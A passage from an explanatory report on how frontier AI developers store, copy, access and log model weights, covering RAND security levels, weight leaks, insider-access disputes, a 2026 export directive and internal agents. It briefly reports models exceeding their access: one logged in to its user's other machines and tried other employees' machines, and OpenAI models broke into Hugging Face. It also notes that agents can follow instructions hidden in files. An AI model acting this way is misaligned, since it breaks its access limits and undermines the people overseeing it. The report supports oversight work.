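As on a research cluster, the log doesn't include what she typed, so it would look much the same whether she sent one test sentence or questioned the model for an hour. Leaving out typed text is reasonable for general-purpose software, since most sessions have nothing to do with AI and may contain passwords or customers' data.

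Other software can fill part of the gap. vLLM has a setting that writes each prompt to the server's technical log. That log wouldn't normally name the engineer, so an investigator would have to match its timestamps to the audit log. Some companies also require engineers to connect through access software such as Teleport, which can record everything shown on screen during a command-line session. Either method would capture the prompts if the company had turned it on before the session began.

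Some of the security work Anthropic announced in August 2026 could also help. Its internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a model server can identify the program calling it. The company has also expanded its monitoring of the machines themselves. Such monitoring typically records which programs start and which network connections they open, so it could reveal an unexpected session on a model server but not the session's content.

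Sometimes the engineer starts a separate copy of the live server with the same weights and settings. Customers aren't affected if the copy crashes, and she can change its code freely. The copy leaves the same records as a research job, so her prompts are missing unless it saves them.

An account name in an audit log no longer proves that a person opened the session. In one of the minor incidents OpenAI reported from its replay tests, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. If an agent acts through its user's account, the log may show the user's name for a session she knew nothing about. An investigator would then need the agent's transcript to determine whether the user or the agent had connected, and why.

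## Where are copies of the weights kept, and what does it take to run one?

In 2023, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", the terabyte or so of numbers that made up Claude. A developer that trains and sells a large model makes many such files. Most sit unused, but someone with the right machine can start the model from any complete copy, and from then on only that machine can record what people ask the model.

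### Kinds of copy

Developers don't publish lists of their copies, so the table below draws on how training and serving software generally works.

| Copy | Why it exists | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | To restart a run after a failure | Weights and the training program's own working data |
| Release candidate | To test a model before release | Weights |
| Backup | To survive the loss of the main store | Whatever the company chose to back up |
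| Data-centre replica | To let nearby servers load the model quickly | Weights in the format that servers use |
| Converted version | To suit a particular chip or save memory | Rearranged or rounded weights |
| Cloud partner's copy | To serve the model from the partner's machines | Weights in the format that servers use |
| Working copy | To fine-tune, study or debug the model | Anything from a full checkpoint to an altered model |

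Training checkpoints are by far the most numerous. MLCommons, an industry group that designs benchmarks for AI hardware, explains why. When one machine in a training cluster fails, the whole run usually stalls, and the program has to go back to its last checkpoint. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day. A common rule of thumb is to save about 20 checkpoints between failures, so that each failure costs at most 5% of the progress since the one before:

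7.76 failures a day × 20 ≈ 155 checkpoints a day

That is one checkpoint every nine minutes. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, MLCommons estimates 967 a day, or one every minute and a half. These are targets, but real jobs also save many checkpoints. Lockwood (2025), of the storage company VAST Data, analysed more than 85,000 from 40 production training jobs, an average of over 2,100 per job.

At 15 terabytes each, a single day's 967 checkpoints come to about 14.5 petabytes, which would cost around $290,000 a month to store at the cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. Training programs therefore usually keep the latest few and delete the rest, while the team sets some aside for longer. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (Mazzie, 2026) lists pausing a run, fine-tuning and reuse among the purposes of checkpoints, along with recovery from faults. The checkpoints a team sets aside for reuse matter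 most for oversight, because people intend to load them again.

A large checkpoint normally consists of many files. In MLCommons' benchmark, 1,024 processes each write at least one file to save a model with a trillion weights. Some clusters first write these files to drives inside the training machines, so parts of a checkpoint could remain on more than a hundred machines after someone deletes the copy in shared storage.

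Serving a model also creates more copies of its weights. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it runs Claude on three kinds of chip. If a developer prepared one model for three kinds of chip at two levels of precision and stored every version in four data centres, it would have 24 copies, not counting backups.

Some copies of the weights may be on another company's machines. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it didn't distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and its technology partner, Microsoft. When a partner holds a copy, its systems produce some of the records, and the developer sees those records only if its agreement with the partner provides for it.

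Working copies are the hardest to count. A researcher might copy a checkpoint because shared storage is slow, or because she wants to change the weights without affecting anyone else. When the project ends, nothing forces her to delete the copy, and a colleague who finds it a year later may not know which model it came from.

### The size of a copy

The size of a set of weights depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of bits that the file uses for each one, b:

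size in bytes = N × b / 8

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The smaller versions come from quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. Developers routinely quantise models to make them cheaper to run.

A training checkpoint is several times larger because it also saves the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that calculates how far to move each weight. For every weight, a typical optimiser keeps two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight itself. These three values take 4 bytes each, adding 12 bytes per parameter to the 2 bytes of the ordinary weights and bringing the checkpoint to about 14 terabytes.

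Published figures are close to this. MLCommons gives 15 terabytes for its trillion-parameter benchmark, including 13.2 terabytes of optimiser state. A table from OpenSFS (2026), which supports open-source storage software, gives 18 terabytes for the same benchmark. Lockwood suggests allowing 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters.

Running the model requires loading the weights but not the optimiser's state. The next table compares the weights' size with the memory of three eight-chip servers, using figures from NVIDIA. The Rubin figure is preliminary.

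| Weights | Left over on a B200 server (1.4 TB) | Left over on a B300 server (2.1 TB) | Left over on a Rubin server (2.3 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 2 TB | Does not fit | 0.1 TB | 0.3 TB |
| 8-bit, 1 TB | 0.4 TB | 1.1 TB | 1.3 TB |
| 4-bit, 0.5 TB | 0.9 TB | 1.6 TB | 1.8 TB |

The leftover memory matters because the server stores intermediate results for every token in the conversations it is handling. OpenSFS lists the dimensions of the benchmark's trillion-parameter model: 128 layers, each with 32 pairs of stored lists, and roughly 135 numbers in a list. At two bytes per number, this gives:

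128 × 32 × 2 × 135 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.2 megabytes per token

With 0.1 terabytes to spare, a B300 server could hold only about 45,000 tokens across all its conversations. At 4 bits, even the older B200 server has room for around 400,000. Many newer models need less memory per token, so these figures are conservative.

One server is therefore enough to run a very large model for a small group of people. A big developer has so many servers that using one more would barely change its total usage. Resuming the original training run takes far more. MLCommons treats 1,024 processes as a reasonable minimum for a model of this size. At one chip per process, that means 128 eight-chip servers, and a job that large is much easier to notice.

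### Keys, code and records

Running an encrypted copy also requires a decryption key. At its second security level, RAND expects strong encryption for stored weights, with the keys in a separate management system that checks who is requesting them. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories should decrypt unreleased weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

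If every load of the weights requires a key, the key system can log who asked to decrypt which copy and when, even if the copy is a backup restored to an unfamiliar machine. But once a program writes an unencrypted copy to disk, loading that copy doesn't require the key and doesn't appear in the log.

The model also needs serving code that matches its architecture and a file that maps text to tokens. A training checkpoint may need conversion, because it is split to match the layout of the cluster that saved it. The developer's engineers have the tools for this because they do it before every release.

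Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a fault in the current model was already present last spring. She restores a backup of the old weights to a research server. The backup system records the restore, the key system records the decryption, and the cluster records her job. She then spends three hours prompting the old model, and only the server she started can record her prompts.

If someone restores a copy of the weights from backup to a research server and leaves it there, a colleague can run it a month later. The backup system's log will have no new entry, because running the restored copy doesn't touch the backup. The research server may have its own storage-access log, but companies often don't keep one for a machine's local drives.

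Even a complete storage-access log gives limited information about who loaded the weights. Model servers load weights whenever they start, usually under an automated account. If 2,000 servers each restart once a week, they add 2,000 routine entries a week that don't name an employee. Some loads don't appear in the log because they don't read a stored file, such as when a reinforcement learning trainer sends new weights directly to the inference servers.

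### RAND's rules on copies

At RAND's second security level, every copy of the weights, tracked or not, must stay on a server and off laptops, and nobody may turn it into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". RAND tolerates untracked copies at this level but expects the company to block or search for any that break these rules.

The simplest way to find copies of the weights is to search for files identical to the original, but this misses copies that have been converted to 8 bits or fine-tuned. To find those, a company would also have to look for very large files in general and ask their owners what they are. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to notice. This is probably true of a 2-terabyte file on an office network, but the same file would stand out much less on a research cluster that writes petabytes of checkpoints.

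At the third level, untracked copies are no longer acceptable. The weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each additional full copy, for instance one for a new data centre. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, and the company monitors and records the copying.

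This rule suits rare events such as a new data centre. It can't apply to each of the 155 checkpoints that a training program saves in a day, so a company would presumably approve the program and its storage location once and treat that storage as a single managed location. The rule would then apply when someone takes a checkpoint out of it. Researchers commonly keep private working copies, and having to request them formally would slow their work noticeably.

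RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use, so that any attempt to read it raises an alarm. It notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective. At the fourth level, the weights stay in physically separate installations, and hardware limits the installations' total output. If the limit were 5% of the weights' size per year, for example, extracting a full copy would take 20 years.

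Signatories to the EU code commit to keeping a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store unreleased weights, with alerts if someone copies the weights to a device the company doesn't manage. The registry would show where the copies are, but the code doesn't require it to list each time someone runs one, so an investigator would still need the records of each machine in the registry.

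### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Model weights have leaked beyond the developer's control in two well-known cases. In one, Meta gave approved researchers and government organisations access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within weeks the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and use it however they wished. Meta said it would continue its open research, and that July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

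The other leak involved the French developer Mistral AI. On 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a strong model of unexplained origin to Hugging Face. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. The copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its model.

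Neither the quantisation nor the watermark limited the damage. Someone soon produced a usable higher-precision version from the quantised files, and the watermark could help only after the leak. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider attribution, and apparently didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

The leaked Mistral copy came from a customer that was allowed to have it, and LLaMA leaked after it was similarly distributed to outsiders. Even a perfect log of Mistral's own storage would have shown only a legitimate delivery. Both companies were fairly willing to share their weights, so the leaks are weak evidence about developers that guard theirs closely. They do show that a leak can't be undone. Once the files had spread, neither company could count the copies or learn what anyone did with them.

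### Retiring a model

On 28 July 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" one of them, a research model it had been testing alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. A day after the announcement, the company found another checkpoint from the same family still receiving a little traffic. Taking the research model out of use should have been fairly simple, because OpenAI describes it as internal-only, so presumably no copies were serving customers around the world.

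Deactivation stops the servers, which is a separate step because a server that has already loaded the weights can keep running after someone deletes the file or withdraws the key. Encryption makes the stored copy useless without the key, and restriction takes away researchers' permission to use it. OpenAI can reverse all three measures. It didn't say in its announcement who can still obtain the key, or whether the measures cover backups and earlier checkpoints.

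Developers have good reasons to keep a model after an incident, because investigators may want to repeat its behaviour and a court or regulator may want the evidence. Developers also keep old models for other purposes. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Retiring a model therefore usually means restricting access to its weights rather than deleting them, and how effective this is depends on who can restore access.

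Deleting every file is a slow and uncertain way to make a model permanently unusable. Backup systems often block deletion for a fixed period to stop attackers from destroying the backups. Destroying the encryption key is quicker because it disables every copy that depends on that key, wherever it is. RAND's fifth level prohibits any alternative way to recover a key, which would make its destruction final. But an unencrypted working copy would still be usable, as would a copy that a cloud partner has encrypted with a different key.

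The company also has to decide what counts as the same model. The optimiser's state in a training checkpoint usually includes a precise copy of the weights, so deleting only the smaller weights file does not delete the model. A fine-tuned copy has slightly different weights but most of the same abilities. Anthropic's interpretability tool, which starts as a copy of the model it explains, can retain some of that model's knowledge. If the company keeps the training data and a checkpoint from a week before the end of training, it can probably recreate most of what it deleted. To find all these versions, the company would need a registry that records which model each copy came from as well as where it is stored.

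*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on 23 July 2026 two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their models. A developer can throttle only the copies it knows are running, so this ability depends on the same inventory.

The EU code's security duties end when a developer securely deletes a model's weights or publishes them. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. As open models improve, an old model may therefore lose its protection under the code even if no one has retired it. To check a company's claim that it has retired a model, an auditor could use an ordinary researcher's account to try to start each copy in the registry, and confirm that every attempt fails and is logged.

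## How many people can reach the weights by each route?

At a large developer, thousands of employees may be able to query the newest model, while perhaps a few dozen can copy its weights to another machine. Public arguments about security often call both "access", and some disagreements about a company's exposure are about which people to count.

### Four kinds of access

| Kind of access | What the person can do | Where the company would find the names |
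|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Send it text and read its answers | Accounts on the internal service |
| Launch jobs | Start programs on a cluster that load and run the weights | The cluster's permissions |
| Read the weights | Get at the numbers themselves, directly or through her own code | Storage permissions and records of approvals |
| Copy the weights | Make another complete set somewhere else | Permissions for storage, backups and decryption keys |

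A storage administrator may be able to copy a checkpoint without permission to run anything on the cluster. A researcher who launches jobs can usually read the weights through her own code, even if she isn't on a list of people with weight access. An engineer who can change the program that starts the model servers has, in effect, whatever access that program has. A company that counted only the names in its storage permissions would miss the researcher and the engineer.

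Time complicates the count too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights must identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 employees may make such requests and that each makes ten a year, for two working days at a time. In a year of 250 working days, the average number of people with access on any one day is:

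200 × 10 × 2 / 250 = 16

The company could truthfully publish either 16 or 200. The figure of 16 better indicates how many accounts a hacker could exploit at a given moment. An investigator looking for who might have taken a copy of the weights last spring would have to start from the 200.

The report gives neither number for Anthropic. It does give the share of employees in security and related roles, 5.2%, because the company's policy had anticipated 5–10%. OpenAI's 2024 account of its research clusters explains how researchers get permission to reach the weights but not how many have it. No developer appears to publish separate headcounts for the four groups.

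The largest relevant figure made public is roughly 50,000, the number of people with contractor access who used Anthropic's models with some filters off. They could send prompts, but nothing suggests that they could access the weights. The number of people who can query a model without the usual safeguards may therefore be much larger than the developer's workforce.

### RAND's recommended ceilings

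RAND's third security level is one of the few standards that specify how many people should have access to the weights. It recommends that at most 100 people be able to run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 be able to make copies. These limits allow 100 people in total if the two smaller groups are entirely within the largest, and 170 if none of the groups overlap.

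These are recommendations, and they don't show how many people have such access at any company. They also cover people who might be able to take the weights, not everyone who may send prompts. A developer could meet all three ceilings and still have thousands of employees prompting an unreleased model every day.

Some of RAND's experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was reduced to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Much of this disagreement depends on how many people need to run their own code on frontier weights. If several hundred researchers do, a limit of 100 would stop many of them from working unless the company gave them a narrower interface. RAND expects such interfaces to ease this conflict considerably.

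Limiting the number of people who can copy the weights also doesn't limit the number of copies. Twenty people could make hundreds, so RAND has separate rules for approving copies. Headcounts also omit automated accounts, which constantly load weights and are controlled by the engineers who can change the code they run. Anthropic's 2025 controls partly cover these engineers by requiring extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code and a cryptographic signature that ties every change to its author.

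### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary document that sets out which protections the company will apply as its models become more capable. In 2025, these included the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers the standard covered.

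Employees stayed on the list, but the company now excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who had persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. It called all other insiders "basic insiders", and the standard still covered them. The distinction depended on permissions, not skill, so an expert hacker who had no such access and couldn't request it would be a basic insider.

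Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the day after the activation. The policy didn't explain which systems "process" weights. He guessed the phrase covered any employee who could work with the weights without going through a restricted, well-secured interface, which could be a large fraction of the technical staff. If so, Anthropic had stopped promising protection against many of the people best placed to steal a model.

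He also thought the change would weaken both protection against outsiders and scrutiny by employees. Criminal groups commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a system that can't stop a dishonest researcher may not stop a criminal who has a researcher's password. Employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but this test is much less useful if the company has said it isn't trying to stop them.

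Anthropic called the change minor. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic reasoned that stolen weights add little to the danger of amateurs building weapons with a model's help, and that the dangers of a model able to do a junior researcher's work don't depend on theft. He replied that someone might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons, and that it could then spread to people with worse intentions. He suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because it couldn't meet the old one, though he also listed innocent explanations. He considered other companies' commitments even weaker.

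How serious the change was depends heavily on what the undefined phrase covers. If it covers every machine that runs a frontier model, then most people who train, study or evaluate models are sophisticated insiders. If it covers only the central store and the key system, there may be a few dozen of them. Greenblatt's broad reading fits the wording better, because a research cluster plainly processes weights. But the controls Anthropic announced that month still apply to the people it excluded. An employee who asks for the weights is a sophisticated insider by definition, and she still needs a second person's approval. Anthropic had controls on such people but declined to promise that the controls would stop them.

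### Staff at cloud partners

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, extended the argument to people who don't work for Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude from their data centres, so their machines hold its weights. Anthropic had said in its policy that it would resist attackers including corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably extract them. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

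He thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk over the following year. But he argued that the policy contained a specific promise, and that a reader would not expect it to exclude employees of Anthropic's commercial rivals.

Two Anthropic employees answered him. Jason Clinton, by then its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in all deployment environments, including those of cloud partners, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the scenario fell outside the policy because of the May change. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer.

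Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He expected there to be fewer such insiders at the partners than at Anthropic, but gave no figure for either.

Habryka was counting everyone who could get to a machine that processes the weights, as the policy's wording suggested, while Karnofsky was counting only people with permission to use the weights. Karnofsky admitted that he wasn't sure why the policy was worded as it was. His reading excludes fewer people from the attackers Anthropic has promised to resist, so the company would also have to resist a data-centre technician who lacks permission. Karnofsky's impression was that it could, though he said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he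 didn't know all the details. Habryka remained doubtful that it could.

The technical evidence is mixed. Amazon says that none of its staff, whatever their privileges, can access customers' data on its Nitro servers, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited time at the hardware have a long record of success. RAND's assessment gives him some support. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, is valuable, but in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production use.

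Anthropic requires its partners to have controls equivalent to its own. Its 2025 report lists controls including audit logs, protection against insiders, code review by several people and approval of access for model deployments. If the partners comply, each should be able to produce a list of the people with permission. Anthropic has not published such a list or its length. Even a published list would leave out the technicians who worried Habryka.

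Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and is built around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. The definitions in this dispute come from version 2.2, so they show which people Anthropic's commitments covered in 2025 but don't establish which people the current commitments cover.

### The June 2026 directive

On Friday 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, which gave the company a practical reason to know exactly who could reach them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the directive, which applied "inside or outside the United States" and included "foreign national Anthropic employees". The government was worried that people could get around the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier.

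Anthropic responded to the order by switching off both models for all customers. Biswas reports in *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and that the company said it had to act abruptly to ensure compliance. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and left its other models running. Running a gateway doesn't require knowing the nationality of everyone who uses a customer's key, so switching the models off for everyone was the quickest way to ensure compliance.

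National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Closing both to customers at the gateway would leave the same weights available to employees through internal assistants, research jobs and evaluations. The article adds that, for companies using such models, compliance covers more than the people who log in directly and can extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes a foreign employee's request to the model. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export, so working in San Francisco doesn't exempt a foreign employee.

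Anthropic would have had to apply the order to its own staff route by route. On the internal assistant, it could have blocked accounts by nationality. On a research cluster, it would have had to stop some employees from starting jobs with these weights while still letting them run other jobs, which would have worked only if the cluster checked the exact checkpoint. It would also have had to deal with sessions that were already open, private working copies, and agents acting through a foreign employee's account, and to decide whether an engineer who restarts a model server but never sends it a prompt has "access".

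Even the number of employees affected is uncertain. Biswas describes them as those without US citizenship, but US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, and the publicly quoted passages of the directive don't show whether it did the same. Whether permanent residents are included could change the count substantially at a company that recruits internationally.

How Anthropic sorted its staff is not public. Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* reported a few days later that the company had not commented on foreign employees' internal access. The article only speculates about who might have been affected, so its headline is not evidence that anyone lost access. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 1 July, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had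 lifted the controls and access was back.

National Law Review calls the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Another government order could come with as little warning, and a developer that can't list everyone who can reach the weights by each route would have to either stop internal work on the model or guess whether it had complied.

### Agents as users

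Until recently, the number of people with access roughly indicated how much a model could be used internally, because people had to type the requests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on its main internal research platform. If that number held around the clock, the agents would work 720,000 hours a day, the same as 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

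A headcount now understates use. One researcher can start a hundred agents in a morning and read the work of only three. Agents can also start further agents, so the number of requests may grow without any new decision by a person. An agent usually works with permissions from an employee or a shared service account. If an employee who may launch jobs on frontier weights passes that permission to fifty agents, the company still has one name on its list, but fifty-one users can start a job.

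Agents that use employees' credentials also change the kind of risk. An employee with access has signed a contract, can lose her job and will probably notice if someone asks her to do something strange. An agent may misread an instruction, or follow a malicious one hidden in a file it was told to summarise. A company that limits weight access to twenty trusted people gets less protection than it expects if each of them runs agents with the same credentials.

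The figure of 30,000 counts agents running at the same time, so the number started over a day or a month could be far higher. It also covers only one platform and doesn't show what the agents were allowed to do. Most may have been editing code or reading documents, with no more access to the weights than a customer has. For oversight, it would be more useful to know how many agents could launch jobs on frontier weights and how many could read the weight files.

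Some agents work close to the weights. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* quotes OpenAI's statement that its research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to "monitor and debug the training run" for new versions of Codex. An agent debugging a training run presumably needs to read the run's logs and may need to restart jobs or change their code. OpenAI doesn't specify in the statement which of these Codex could do.

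A company can count agents accurately if it gives each one its own identity, linked to the person who started it and limited to the permissions its task requires. If thousands of agents share an account, the logs can show how many requests the account made but not how many agents made them. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when many evaluation runs shared one credential for its package server.

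### What developers could publish

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* asks developers to publish, among other things, a headcount of people with access, mainly to help outsiders judge the risk from insiders and how few people control a powerful system. A large headcount means more people who could steal the weights, while a very small one may mean that only a handful of executives can use the system's capabilities. Because no number rules out both risks, the accompanying details about seniority and tiers of access matter as much as the total.

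The paper's definition of an internally deployed model also affects the count. Earlier work mostly used the term for models available only inside the company. This paper includes any model that does privileged internal work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Under the older definition, a developer could stop reporting a model's internal users on the day of its release, even though the same employees would still use it with the same special permissions.

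Several of the other proposed disclosures would help account for agents. Developers would report how long their models typically work without human steering, from seconds to days, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They would also report the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, and list prohibited uses. The paper's examples of prohibited uses include access to clusters of AI chips and a model changing its own weights. A company that published these alongside its headcount would give a much better idea of how much its staff can do with their access.

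The paper gives four disclosures priority over the headcount: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, how internal models' capabilities differ from public ones, the safeguards in place, and human review of changes to training. It puts these first because they offer significant benefits at little cost or risk to the company. It acknowledges that information about which employees have access is sensitive, since a published list would show spies whom to approach. The public would therefore get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators could get more. Rough totals for each of the four kinds of access would reveal little to a spy, so there is a reasonable case for giving them higher priority.

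Reports would appear every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changed significantly. According to the paper, outsiders may find them hard to verify. A headcount should be easier to check than most of the contents, because an auditor could compare it with the permissions in the company's identity system on a date the auditor chooses. The paper also notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks from internal deployment, so this kind of outside check is no longer unusual.

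### Counts by route

The estimates below are order-of-magnitude figures for a large developer, based on the size of such companies and the number of people each kind of work normally needs.

| Route | Who counts | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Staff who can start or change jobs on frontier weights | Estimate: hundreds, because several teams train models and many of their members start their own jobs |
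| Research and interpretability | Staff who can run their own code on frontier weights | Estimate: hundreds, since this research usually needs custom code; RAND's ceiling for arbitrary code with limited output is 100 |
| Evaluation harnesses | Staff who can test unreleased or less restricted models | Unknown; many are probably also in the two groups above |
| Assistants and agents for staff | Employees who can query internal models | Estimate: thousands, because most technical staff and many others use them |
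| Agents on internal platforms | Agents running at once, whatever their permissions | Published: about 30,000 on Anthropic's main research platform |
| Contractors' tools | People who query models through outside vendors | Published: roughly 50,000 at Anthropic under the setting that switched off filters |
| Staging and shadow servers | Engineers who prepare releases | Estimate: dozens, because a release involves several specialised teams |
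| Debugging | Engineers who can open a session on a live model server | Estimate: dozens or more, because round-the-clock cover takes several people for each system |
| Stored copies and backups | Staff who can copy or restore weights | Unknown; RAND's ceiling for making copies is 20 |
| Cloud partners | Partners' staff with permission to use the weights, or with physical access to the machines | Unknown; Karnofsky expected fewer authorised people at the partners than at Anthropic |
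| Outside evaluators | People from other organisations who test models or investigate incidents | Published for one case: three investigators at OpenAI in 2026; otherwise unknown |

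## Which routes could be closed or moved behind a logged interface?

A developer can limit unrecorded use of its models by letting fewer people run them or by changing how those people work. Some jobs don't need a frontier model, and many that do could send their requests through a service that logs them. A small amount of low-level engineering will probably always need direct access to the machines.

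### Three tests of whether a route is avoidable

A route counts as avoidable here if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes:

- Can the work stop?
- Can it use a smaller model?
- Can it go through an interface that logs it?

If the work stops, nobody runs the weights for it. If a smaller model takes over the work, people may still run that model without a full record, but they can do less harm with it. Moving the work behind a logged interface keeps the frontier model in use and improves only the record. To be of much use, the record has to include the prompts, the outputs, the exact checkpoint and any code that altered the model, and the person using the interface must not be able to edit the record.

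Developers don't appear to have published such an assessment, so the answers below are judgements based on how people normally do this work.

| Route | Can the work stop? | Can it use a smaller model? | Can it go through a logged interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | For weeks, at a high cost | To try out methods, but not for the final run | Mostly, if teams share one service for training and generating text |
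| Research and interpretability | For weeks, though audits before a release would have to wait | Often, while a method is new | Mostly, if the interface accepts researchers' code |
| Evaluation harnesses | Some tests can, but not those a release depends on | Only to check that the harness works | Yes |
| Assistants and agents for staff | For weeks | For much everyday work | Yes, and most requests probably do already |
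| Staging and shadow servers | Only if the developer stops releasing models | For some load tests | Yes |
| Debugging | No | Sometimes | Mostly, but not when the serving software itself is broken |
| Restored copies | Usually | Not if the question is about the old model | Yes, if copies may start only on logged servers |

Staff assistants are the easiest to move, because their requests already go to a central service and the developer only has to store their text. Evaluations are nearly as easy. The developer could put each new checkpoint behind a logged internal endpoint and have every evaluation harness use it, including those that training programs start automatically.

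Smaller models are mainly useful during development, such as when people are writing a new training program. The actual run has to use the frontier model because its purpose is to train or measure that model.

A load test often doesn't need a trained model, even a small one, because vLLM can give a model of the right shape random weights. Nobody could learn anything from such a model, but the test results are only approximate because it writes gibberish of unrealistic length.

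Debugging is the hardest route to move behind a logged interface. A logged debugging service could let an engineer choose a server, send it a prompt and see the token probabilities, which would cover much of the work in an investigation like Anthropic's in 2025. But the service depends on the model server, so an engineer has to work on that server directly when it won't start or when she is rewriting its software.

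### RAND's three interfaces

The best-known proposal for restricting how staff use weights is in RAND's third security level. To meet that level, a company must apply at least one of three permitted interfaces to every copy of the weights: reviewed functions (A), any code with capped output (B), or a room with an isolated network (C).

Under alternative A, RAND's forward and backward functions for fine-tuning exchange numbers instead of text. The forward function accepts embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, and returns the last layer's outputs. The researcher's code calculates the loss from these outputs, and the backward function carries the resulting gradients back to the input. RAND doesn't explain how the weights get updated, but the server would presumably do this, so the researcher would never see the weights.

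This would stop a thief, but the inputs would be hard to store and review. In a model as wide as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one embedding vector takes about 14 kilobytes at two bytes per number, compared with about four bytes for the token as text, so a full log of the inputs would be some 3,600 times as large as a text log. A researcher could also send vectors that don't match any word, which a reviewer couldn't read. An interface that accepts only tokens would avoid both problems.

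For alternative B, RAND's example server has one channel for sending in code and data, and another that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. The calculation for text, at four bytes per token, is:

400,000 bytes per hour / 4 bytes per token = 100,000 tokens per hour

That is about 75,000 words, or a novel every hour. The calculation for a terabyte of weights is:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes / 400,000 bytes per hour = 2,500,000 hours ≈ 285 years

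The next table shows how long different things would take to leave the server.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| An answer of 500 tokens | 2 KB | 18 seconds |
| A book of 100,000 words | About 530 KB | 80 minutes |
| A trillion weights at 4 bits each | 0.5 TB | About 143 years |
| A trillion weights at 8 bits each | 1 TB | About 285 years |

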